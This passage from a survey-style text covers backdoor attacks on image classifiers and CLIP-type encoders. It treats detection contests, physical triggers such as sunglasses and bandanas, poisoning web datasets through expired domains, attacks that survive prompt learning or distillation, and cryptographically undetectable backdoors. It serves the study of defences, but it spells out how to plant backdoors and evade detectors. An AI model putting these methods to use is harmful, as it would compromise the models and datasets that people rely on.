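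Detecting a backdoor is much easier when it was added by fine-tuning a known clean model, because a detector can compare the two sets of weights. The organisers therefore trained models from scratch where they could, so that each had very different weights. This suits a test of whether detectors can work without a clean copy to compare against.

The programme later added contests for repairing models, including an image-classification round in June 2024 with 24 hidden models. For a backdoored model, the main score was

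$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{CA}_{\text{after}}}{\text{CA}_{\text{before}}}.$$

A repair that reduces the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A repair that reduces both rates to zero scores 0, as does one that changes nothing. BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate would give the first of these 0.55 and the second 0.5. Fidelity is therefore better at exposing defences that stop an attack by ruining the classifier, as several did in the ImageNet experiments.

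The score still measures only the response to the original trigger. It would therefore miss the dormant backdoors that *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (NeurIPS 2024) found with a separate measure, the backdoor existence coefficient. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

TrojAI tested detectors on increasingly varied triggers. The Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022 focused on backdoors made to be hard to detect. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, report that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries.

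The detection contest used 3,000 networks, divided equally into training, validation and test sets. Each network classified images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB. Half the networks had a backdoor, with either a patch or a blended trigger. To hide each backdoor, the organisers fine-tuned a clean network on poisoned data while penalising differences from clean networks. They also trained the network to ignore patterns that merely resembled the trigger.

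In CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), teams received the test networks but not their labels. The rules allowed only five submissions in the final test phase, which made it hard to work out the labels by trial and error. They also barred teams from training additional backdoored networks, so that teams with more computing power would not have an advantage.

Two further contests used networks that were known to have a backdoor. Entrants had to identify the target class in one and the position and shape of the trigger patch in the other. The organisers scored the second by overlap, meaning the area shared by the predicted and actual patches divided by the total area they cover. A correctly shaped 4 × 4 square that is one pixel off both horizontally and vertically scores 39%. For comparison, the organisers ran the published detectors Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS. MNTD trains a classifier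 on networks' outputs for chosen inputs, much like litmus patterns, and ABS stimulates individual neurons to see which ones can change the prediction.

| Task | Measure | Best team | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoored networks | AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% | 28.6% | 41.6% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% | 5.5% | – |
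| Detect the backdoored networks in the final round | AUC | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.498 | 0.490 |

The published detectors did far worse than expected from their original papers. Neural Cleanse had correctly separated all six backdoored models from their clean counterparts in its inventors' tests, but its AUC here was 0.737. The two results are compatible because the attacks here were much harder to detect, but the earlier result did not show how quickly performance would drop once an attacker tried to avoid detection.

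In another contest, the teams were the attackers. Each had to plant specified backdoors in 200 MNIST networks, with an attack success rate above 97%, and make them hard for three detectors to recognise. A team's score was the highest AUC among those detectors, so lower was better. Standard backdoors scored 0.941 and the organisers' own evasive ones scored 0.739. The best three teams scored 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542.

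A flaw in the scoring meant that even detectable backdoors could produce these scores, which look like random guessing. An AUC of 0.1 is as informative as 0.9, because the defender can reverse the detector's answers. Teams could lower their score by pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, but anyone who reversed those detectors' answers could still detect the backdoors. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning methods still beat the organisers' backdoors after accounting for this. The winning methods also reduced MNTD to chance, even though the organisers had trained it on the submitted networks.

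For the final round, the organisers used the attack method of NJUST, the second-placed attacking team, to produce 1,000 new MNIST networks, half of them backdoored. The published detectors performed close to chance, but two teams separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones perfectly. Exness, which had won the main detection contest, scored 0.997. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor can evade all existing detectors and still be easy to find with a new one.

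Exness, one of the winning teams, calculated simple statistics for the weights in each layer and trained a basic model to recognise backdoored networks from them. Another winning team, IUB, applied a time-series classifier directly to the weights. Most winning entries used different methods for different datasets and architectures. The main contest supplied 1,000 labelled training networks, 250 for each dataset, all made by the same organisers.

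Someone who downloads one suspicious model has no such collection. The backdoored networks had also had an extra stage of fine-tuning, and if the clean ones had not, a detector could partly have been recognising the fine-tuning instead of the backdoor. TrojAI's experience with fine-tuned models makes this a serious possibility. The near-perfect scores are strong evidence that these particular backdoors left traces in the weights, but the conditions were much more favourable to the detector than in TrojAI's tests across rounds, where good results often did not carry over to the next set of models.

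## Tests closer to real use: physical triggers, web data and downloaded models

In the contests and almost all laboratory tests, researchers added the trigger to the image file themselves. An attacker who wants to fool a camera at a door has to wear or hold the trigger, and its appearance then depends on the light, the distance and the camera. The attacker also needs to get poisoned images into someone else's dataset, or a poisoned model onto someone else's computer.

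### Sunglasses, stickers and a bandana

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, a CVPR 2021 paper, tested everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. They photographed ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects. This gave 3,205 photographs, 535 without an object and 2,670 with one. They then retrained the last layers of three face-recognition networks to recognise the ten people. The attacker used false labels, as in BadNets, and had no control over training. With a poisoning rate of 25%, the averages over all ten possible target people were:

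| Trigger | VGG16, attack success rate / clean accuracy | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% / 98% | 98% / 90% | 96% / 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 92% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 93% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 95% / 97% | 81% / 94% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 94% |
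| Clip-on earrings | 69% / 92% | 58% / 89% | 85% / 63% |

According to the paper, every trigger except the earrings succeeded more than 90% of the time, but white tape on DenseNet did not. The paper also understates the effect on clean accuracy, which it calls negligible. Networks without a backdoor reached 99% to 100%, so dots and tattoos lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy by about nine points.

The earrings did badly because of their position. Face-recognition networks rely mainly on the middle of the face, and when Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings there, the success rate on VGG16 rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses and the bandana to the neck lowered their rates to 81% and 72%. On DenseNet, triggers away from the face still worked 86% to 100% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to between 63% and 82%. Wenger and colleagues think that when a network can't make good use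 of the trigger, it links ordinary facial features to the target person instead, and then misidentifies people who aren't wearing a trigger.

A poisoning rate of 25% is very high for a dataset with ten classes. Training used 80% of the clean photographs, or 428, so the attacker added about 143 poisoned ones. The target person had only about 43 clean training photographs, which means roughly three-quarters of the photographs labeled as that person showed the trigger.

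Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who contributes photographs of ten people to a dataset that already contains 65 public figures. A quarter of the contributed photographs showed the trigger and were labeled with the name of one of the public figures. The sunglasses, bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, the dots 85% and the white tape 68%. The attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the object, because networks trained on faces with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas responded to the real objects about as reliably as to the digital ones.

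Other people may own objects similar to a physical trigger and activate the backdoor by accident, a problem that a pattern of pixels can avoid. The owner of the system may then notice that it identifies everyone in a hat as the same person. When the volunteers put on 26 common accessories, more than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with headbands and hats among the worst. The same accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor only about 20% of the time. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it, but this was because three volunteers wore glasses in their clean photographs. With those three people removed, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. An attacker can reduce accidental activation by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects to the training data, though this did not eliminate it for the bandana.

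### Blur, distance and camera angle

Wenger and colleagues imitated poor cameras by blurring the test photographs, compressing them or adding noise, without changing the training images. The sunglasses and bandana triggers kept working even when the distortion visibly reduced accuracy on photographs without a trigger. With some of the smaller triggers, the attack's success rate fell roughly in step with the network's accuracy, so distortion strong enough to stop the attack often prevented normal recognition too. In a small test with frames from phone videos filmed in a new setting, the bandana worked 95% of the time.

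These experiments did not vary the camera angle. Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, object that the volunteers faced the camera at a suitable distance, and that the test photographs closely resembled the poisoned training images. Their own attack prepares the network for worse conditions. In every round of training, each poisoned image $x+\delta$ has an even chance of going through a random transformation $T$:

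$$x+\delta\;\mapsto\;\begin{cases}T(x+\delta) & \text{with probability } 0.5\\ x+\delta & \text{with probability } 0.5\end{cases}$$

The transformations imitate a tilted head, a camera to the side or above, a different distance, a change in lighting, and camera noise. To imitate a change in distance, for example, they scale the image by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2.

Xue and colleagues used 100 people with 100 training photographs each and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Under difficult physical conditions, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with the transformations and less than 11% without them. Under simple conditions it reached 100%. Angle, distance and light together can therefore almost disable a physical backdoor trained without the transformations, although these figures don't show how much of the loss comes from the angle alone. Although the poisoning rate was low, the roughly 50 poisoned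 images would make up a third of one person's training photographs if they all carried that person's name.

The attacker here intervenes in every round of training. An attacker who controls only the data could instead add already transformed copies to the dataset, and the random rotations and shifts that many users apply during training would help the attack a little.

Newer physical tests vary the conditions more deliberately, but much of this work concerns object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relation between objects as its trigger, rather than one object's appearance. It reports success rates near 100% for two kinds of attack in four videos with varied light, angle and distance, and a 5% drop in two videos with more extreme angles and longer distances. The trigger in *DETOUR* (2026) is a mug. The attacker photographs it from several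 sides and inserts it into the training images at many positions and sizes, so the detector learns the mug itself rather than one view of it.

*BadCLIP++* (2026) presents an attack on models that connect images with text. To test it on physical objects, the researchers printed the trigger on stickers and put them on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit and food packages. They bent, rotated or partly covered some of the stickers and photographed the objects with two phones. They then gave the unedited photographs to a model that had learned the trigger only from digital images. This test is closer to a real attack than one in which the test photographs come from the same session as the poisoned training photographs.

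Physical triggers no longer require false labels either. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, published at the AI conference AAAI, describes an attack that changes training images in ways people can't see and keeps their labels correct. As in the hidden-trigger attack, the physical object is absent from the training set and first appears when the attacker uses the backdoor.

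### Detectors and physical triggers

Wenger and colleagues ran four published detectors on their models, using the original code and the six triggers that worked:

| Detector | What it had to find | Found, lowest to highest result across triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Backdoored models | 0% to 60% |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned training images | 41% to 45% |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned training images | 41% to 54% |
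| STRIP, at a 5% false positive rate | Triggered test images | 11% to 41% |

Neural Cleanse did best on the dots and missed the bandana and both tattoos completely. Wenger and colleagues found that STRIP's blending makes a real object much fainter than a high-contrast digital patch.

The other two failures are weaker evidence about physical triggers, because a digital patch might also have escaped detection at this poisoning rate. Wenger and colleagues attribute the failures to similar neuron activations in photographs of people with and without sunglasses, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. But spectral signatures gives high scores to the smaller group within a class, which here was the clean one, with 43 photographs against about 143 poisoned ones. Any rule that treats the smaller cluster as suspect has the same problem.

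*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) mainly contributes a way to build physical backdoor datasets without taking new photographs. It searches large collections such as ImageNet for objects that already appear beside many of the things to be classified, then relabels those pictures. Models trained on the result behaved like those trained on purpose-made photographs. Attackers could use the same method. The paper overstates the difference between physical and digital triggers when it says that physical ones resist all defences against digital ones, since Neural Cleanse detected 60% of the models with dot triggers.

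*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) presents a method that searches for natural accessories used as triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, because ordinary trigger inversion often returns scattered dots that nobody could wear. The right accessory was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying everything. The gain is modest, and the researchers already knew that the face-recognition network they tested was compromised.

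### Buying part of a published dataset

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do this in practice.

The maintainers of very large image datasets usually publish a list of links, each with a caption or label, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the images themselves. Users then download the images from the original websites, perhaps years later. Whoever controls a website can change what its links return, even though the list stays the same. Domain names also expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them. The buyer controls every image the list links to on that domain, so anyone who later downloads the dataset receives whatever the buyer puts there.

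Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired in 2022 and the cost of buying them. The image counts in the fourth column are calculated from the shares they report.

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Replaceable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10%, about 747,000 images | At least 5 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05%, about 204,000 images | At least 10 |
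| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08%, about 2,600 images | At least 29 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17%, about 4,400 images | At least 3 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61%, about 610 images | At least 7 |

Buying expired domains for $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is more than 40,000 pictures in either dataset. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. On the day COYO-700M was released, the domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale for less than $1,000, because collecting the images had taken nearly a year.

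Carlini and colleagues obtained the download figures by buying domains, logging the requests and returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker can't edit the captions but can still create a false label by uploading an image that doesn't match its caption, such as a cat with the trigger under the caption "airplane". The supply of suitable captions on domains that are for sale limits the attack.

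To test such replacements, Carlini and colleagues chose captions whose images they could have replaced for $1,000, swapped those images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases, and in over 90% when the aim was to have it classified as unsuitable for work. This was targeted poisoning without a trigger, so the results don't directly measure how well a backdoor would work. For backdoors, they rely on earlier experiments with image-and-text models, in which poisoning 0.01% of the data was often enough and some attacks worked with 0.001%. An attacker could afford to control that much of the dataset, but the researchers didn't plant a backdoor through a purchased domain.

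Attackers can also poison training data by editing websites that are open to anyone. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a fixed schedule and saves its articles in a predictable order. Someone who makes a malicious edit just before an article is saved can get it into the permanent copy, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could affect 6.5% of English articles, before allowing for blocked accounts and limits on editing. The attack mainly threatens text datasets, though some image datasets take pictures from Wikipedia articles.

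### What the keepers of datasets changed

Users can detect replaced images with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one pixel does. The dataset's maintainer computes $h_i=H(x_i)$ for each original image and publishes it beside the link. A user who downloads $x'_i$ discards it unless $H(x'_i)=h_i$.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish such hashes, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Hashes help only if someone checks the downloaded files against them. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts used them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

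The check also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest, so a strict check would reject about 62% of the images still available. Looser fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep them, but an attacker can construct a poisoned image with the same loose fingerprint as the original. Hashes also can't detect images that were already poisoned when the dataset's maintainer made the list.

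*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) argues that poisoned web data may be less dangerous than researchers had believed, even if it gets into the training set. Adding more poisoned images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect, so few poisoning levels work against a defender who tries both detection and repair. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests of their own defences, these stopped every poisoning attack and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. The defences used trusted images equal to 1% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% (about 32,000 verified images) on ImageNet. The paper also found that an attacker who can alter the model's weights largely avoids this trade-off, which makes downloaded models the more serious case.

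### Encoders that learned from poisoned data

Many users download an encoder, a network that turns an image into features, and add their own small classifier. Two common ways of training encoders don't need class labels, so a defender can't look for false labels.

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns from pictures and their captions. It has one encoder for images and another for text. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image features $u_i$ and text features $v_i$, half of its training loss is

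$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}},$$

and the other half swaps images and texts. The loss falls when each picture lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply it penalises mistakes. To classify a new picture, the user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of an airplane", and picks the nearest. If the attacker pairs many triggered pictures with captions about airplanes, the cheapest way to lower the loss on them is to move anything that contains the trigger towards those captions. The rates that Carlini and colleagues cite are tiny by the standards of CIFAR-10 experiments. In a dataset of three million pairs, 0.01% is 300 and 0.001% is 30.

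Self-supervised training uses images without labels. It typically makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and teaches the network to give both copies similar features. An attack presented at ICCV in 2023 poisons this process by adding the same faint pattern to pictures of one class. If the pattern survives the alterations, the network can match the copies by the pattern as well as by the object, which moves the features of the pattern and the class close together. A classifier later trained on these features then also links the pattern to the class, even if its own training images are clean and correctly labelled.

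CleanCLIP, a defence from the same conference, fine-tunes a suspect CLIP model on clean image-caption pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning would leave much of the backdoor in place, so CleanCLIP also trains the model to match each image, and each caption, with an altered copy of itself. These two added tasks train the image and text encoders separately, which should weaken the learned link between the trigger and the target caption.

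### BadBone: a backdoor that needs the user's own adaptation

*BadBone* (2026) attacks users who adapt a large downloaded model, the backbone, by visual prompt learning. This method leaves the model $f$ unchanged. The user learns a pattern of pixels $p$, the prompt, that goes onto every image, and then translates the model's old classes into new ones with a mapping $m$:

$$\hat y(x)=m\big(f(x\oplus p)\big).$$

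The attacker trains the backbone so that the trigger works only together with such a prompt:

| | Image without trigger | Image with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone as downloaded | Normal answer | Normal answer |
| Backbone with a learned prompt | Normal answer | Target class |

The user creates the prompt without the attacker's help, so the attacker has to prepare the model before the prompt exists. An earlier attack on self-supervised encoders gave triggered images features similar to those of the target class. According to *BadBone*, that approach doesn't transfer to prompted models because it optimises the encoder without accounting for its interaction with the prompt.

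Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports the main results. In one test of the unadapted model, the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it succeeded close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six poisoned models as clean. MNTD identified the larger models as poisoned with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. Channel-Lipschitz pruning suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use, and D-BR, another repair method, had no effect on the backdoor.

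Scanners such as Neural Cleanse look for an input that makes the model misbehave, but the trigger does not have this effect in the downloaded model. This differs from the failures in the 30,000-model study, where data-free detectors missed common backdoors in pre-trained models. Since a clean scan of a backbone does not guarantee that a classifier built from it is safe, it would make sense to scan the adapted classifier too, with its prompt in place, because the trigger then works without any further condition. The paper itself proposes tests that compare the effects of the prompt alone and the trigger alone.

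The attack requires the victim to use prompt learning and follow the class mapping that the model's provider recommends. The attacker also has to know roughly what the model is for. When the attacker prepared the backdoor with images too unlike the victim's, the trigger still worked in one case, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its real task.

### A backdoor that survives copying into a new network

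Users can also adapt a model by distillation, in which they train a new network, the student, to reproduce the downloaded model's outputs on clean images. This removes ordinary backdoors well, since the student never sees the trigger. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, built an attack called DAR to survive it. The attacker controls the original model's training and looks for a pattern $p$ that many clean images already come close to, for instance in the $4\times4$ pixels of one corner. If $\phi(x)$ is that part of the image and $d$ a measure of distance, every training image with

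$$d\big(\phi(x),p\big)<t$$

gets the target class as its label. The threshold $t$ determines how many images qualify, 5% in the corner version. To activate the backdoor, the attacker pastes $p$ into the corner. A second version does the same with the image's low frequencies and relabels 3%. Clean images that satisfy the rule also turn up during distillation, and the student learns from the original model's answers to them.

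| Attack on ImageNet | Success on the original ResNet50 | Success on the distilled ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11% | 0.11% |
| Blended | 99.89% | 0.10% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.09% |
| Refool | 97.73% | 0.80% |
| DAR, corner | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| DAR, low frequencies | 100% | 96.65% |

With a smaller pair of networks, DAR's rates after distillation were 94.83% and 98.96%, so one of the four results is slightly below the "above 96%" stated in the abstract.

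Like the clean-image attack, DAR misclassifies ordinary pictures that happen to satisfy its rule. About 5% of all pictures satisfy the corner version's rule, so with 1,000 classes the model predicts the target class about 50 times as often as it should. The measured losses of accuracy fit this. Five per cent of ResNet50's 76.74% clean accuracy is 3.8 points, and the corner version lost 3.6. The expected loss for the frequency version was 2.3 points, and it lost 2.1. Counting how often a downloaded model predicts each class on a balanced set of clean pictures would therefore be a simple test for this kind of backdoor.

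### Checking images sent to a suspect encoder

If scanning the model is unreliable, the user can still check each incoming image. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports that PatchProcessing, an earlier detector that adapts STRIP to encoders, performs poorly on convolutional networks. It also reports that DeDe, another earlier detector, trains an additional network on other data and works well only if those data resemble the encoder's own training set. *BackdoorIDS* needs only the incoming image and the suspect encoder, without labels, extra data or a reference model, so it suits someone who has downloaded an encoder and knows nothing about its origin.

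Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, use the half of CLIP that other detectors ignore. An ordinary photograph of a dog lies close to the caption "a photo of a dog" and also to other ways of saying the same thing. A triggered image has learned to match one target caption and lies farther from its paraphrases. Their method, subspace detection, rewrites the predicted caption in several ways and finds the low-dimensional space $S$ that the rewritten captions span. In its simplest form, the suspicion score for image features $u$ would be the distance

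$$\lVert u-P_S\,u\rVert,$$

where $P_Su$ is the nearest point to $u$ in that space. Song and colleagues refine this by searching within the space for the region that best separates clean from poisoned images. They report that it clearly outperforms existing detectors against the strongest current attacks. The method depends on a text encoder, so it can't protect an encoder trained on images alone. An attacker who knows about it could also pair the triggered pictures with many paraphrases of the target caption instead of one, which would attack the difference it measures.

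### Demonstrations and incidents

None of these studies documents an attacker's backdoor active in an image classifier in real use. Researchers created the stop signs, sunglasses and poisoned backbones as demonstrations. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of BadBone's attack in deployed systems, which is unsurprising for a method published in 2026.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks made through purchased domains by searching for domains that had changed owner and now returned different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, one domain with more than ten images met both conditions, and it belonged to a reseller who returned an advertisement for every request. An exact comparison of the files found two more, but their owners had let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images. In LAION-400M, more than 175 million images had changed since the dataset's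 release. The researchers sampled a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

That search covered one route into two datasets and ended in 2022. It provides little evidence about poisoned models on download sites or insiders who supply training data. A successful backdoor attack would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because a single misread face or road sign looks like an ordinary mistake unless somebody keeps the image and suspects a trigger.

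Finding a backdoor in a downloaded model is not enough to show that someone planted it. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 backdoors in 56 models from the internet. They regard all of them as natural backdoors, which arise without an attacker, like the "natural trojans" in TrojAI. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them. To establish an attack, an investigator would need evidence beyond the model's behaviour, such as the poisoned images or a record of who changed the data or the weights.

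## What mathematical results establish

Proofs can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but many proofs in this field are about classifiers far simpler than the ones in use.

### Spare capacity

Gu and colleagues put their first trigger in a corner that is dark in every ordinary MNIST digit. Suppose a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, is trained on these images. The weight of a pixel that is always zero in clean digits has no effect on how they are classified. Training on poisoned images in which that pixel is bright can therefore raise its weight until the pixel overrides the rest of the image, without reducing accuracy on clean digits.

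Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this idea into a general measure, the memorisation capacity. Let $h^*$ be the rule that gives every image its true label. A family of classifiers has a capacity of at least $k$ if there are $k$ separate sets of images $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ in the family satisfies

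$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all }x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1.$$

The classifier gives arbitrary answers on the extra sets, such as digits with a bright corner, but makes no mistakes on images drawn from $D$, the distribution of ordinary images.

Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack exists if the family of classifiers can memorise at least one set of triggered images, and that none exists if it cannot memorise any. In the first case, some classifier in the family fits both the clean and the poisoned data perfectly. A learner that requires a perfect fit must choose such a classifier, and a classifier that fits enough random triggered images will classify most new ones the same way. In the second case, a successful backdoor would itself be a memorised set, which contradicts the assumption.

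The number of poisoned images that guarantees success is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathrm{VC}+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered images on which the attack may fail, $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC is a standard measure of how complex the family is. The number of clean images does not appear in the formula. An attacker who needs 500 poisoned images for a small dataset therefore needs no more for a huge one, which agrees with the tiny poisoning rates that work on web-scale data.

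The capacity of linear classifiers depends on unused directions, meaning those in which clean images do not vary. If clean images vary in only $s$ of $d$ dimensions and a gap separates the true classes, the capacity is at least $d-s$. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so if 100 of them were always dark, the capacity would be at least 100. If the clean data instead fill a solid region of the space, the capacity of linear classifiers through the origin is zero. This may explain why Khan and Abusager could plant a patch in very simple models, since a model needs an unused direction rather than a large number of weights.

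The theorems assume two classes, false labels and a learner that can reach zero training error. They also define an attack as successful only if the model still classifies clean inputs perfectly, so a backdoor that slightly reduces accuracy may be possible even when the capacity is zero. Manoj and Blum calculated the capacity for simple families of classifiers, not for deep networks.

"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves that filtering out enough poisoned images is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists the backdoor, so a method for one task yields a method for the other. The result assumes that the learner knows in advance which image changes could be triggers.

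### Triggers and natural features

Defenders rarely have that knowledge, and without it the task may have no correct answer. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. But a dataset could contain many cats in hats by chance. If the two datasets were identical, any detector would have to give the same answer for both, although only one came from an attacker.

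An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. These examples are strong evidence that detection needs assumptions, but they do not formally prove that detection without assumptions is impossible.

The paper's own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training images contain that feature. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more image:

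$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

A feature is strong if each new training image containing it helps the model a great deal. A rare dog breed is a strong feature, while grass is a weak one because another picture containing it changes little. An effective trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned images, since it has no effect on the model's predictions without poisoned training images and controls them with such images. A natural feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would make a better trigger.

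To measure the strength of features, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack and estimated how much each training image affects the prediction for every other image. They proved that the poisoned images are the unique solution of an optimisation problem if these estimates are accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than any other feature present in as many images. Solving that problem exactly is impractical, so their detector uses an approximate search that the proof does not cover.

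The assumption failed in one of eight tests. With 5% of the training set poisoned, a random half still contained about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough to make the backdoor fully effective, so adding one more made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples fixed this, but a defender unaware of the attack would have had no obvious reason to change the sample size.

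Retrained models classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly in all eight tests after the detector removed the most suspicious 10% of training images (20% in one test). An older method without this guarantee did slightly better in six tests but much worse in one, at 71%. The proof makes its assumption explicit, but the detector did not consistently outperform the older method.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

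*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that two kinds of defender may be unable to find a backdoor even if they know what kind to look for.

One kind of defender can only submit inputs and see the model's answers. To hide a backdoor from this defender, the attacker adds a checker for digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The checker reads one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and it overrides the model's normal answer if the signature is valid. An attacker with the key can change an input slightly so that it contains a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ would require forging a signature. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help in finding new ones. This construction works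 for any classifier and needs only the standard assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The second defender can read all the weights and the training data. Here the proof covers a special type of network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and learns only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an image shifts the quantity inside each cosine by about $\pi$. Since $\cos(a+\pi)=-\cos a$, every term changes sign, and so does the network's output. A defender would have to solve lattice problems to distinguish the attacker's vectors from honest ones, and cryptographers believe these problems are hard even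 for quantum computers. If they are right, no efficient detector, including spectral signatures, can find the backdoor in this network.

This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. Anyone who sees an image before and after the attacker adds the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it produces the same outputs but has zero gradient for every loss function. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then leaves the network and its backdoor unchanged. They left open whether a backdoor hidden from someone reading the weights can also survive such fine-tuning.

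These proofs apply to an attacker who controls training, or at least its random numbers, not to one who can only slip images into a dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning would be undetectable, because spectral methods had worked against it. Later adaptive attacks evaded those methods, which weakens that reason. The signature construction works for any classifier, but the stronger proof, for a defender who can read the weights, does not cover standard image classifiers, because training adjusts all their layers.

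### Poisoned data and secret rules

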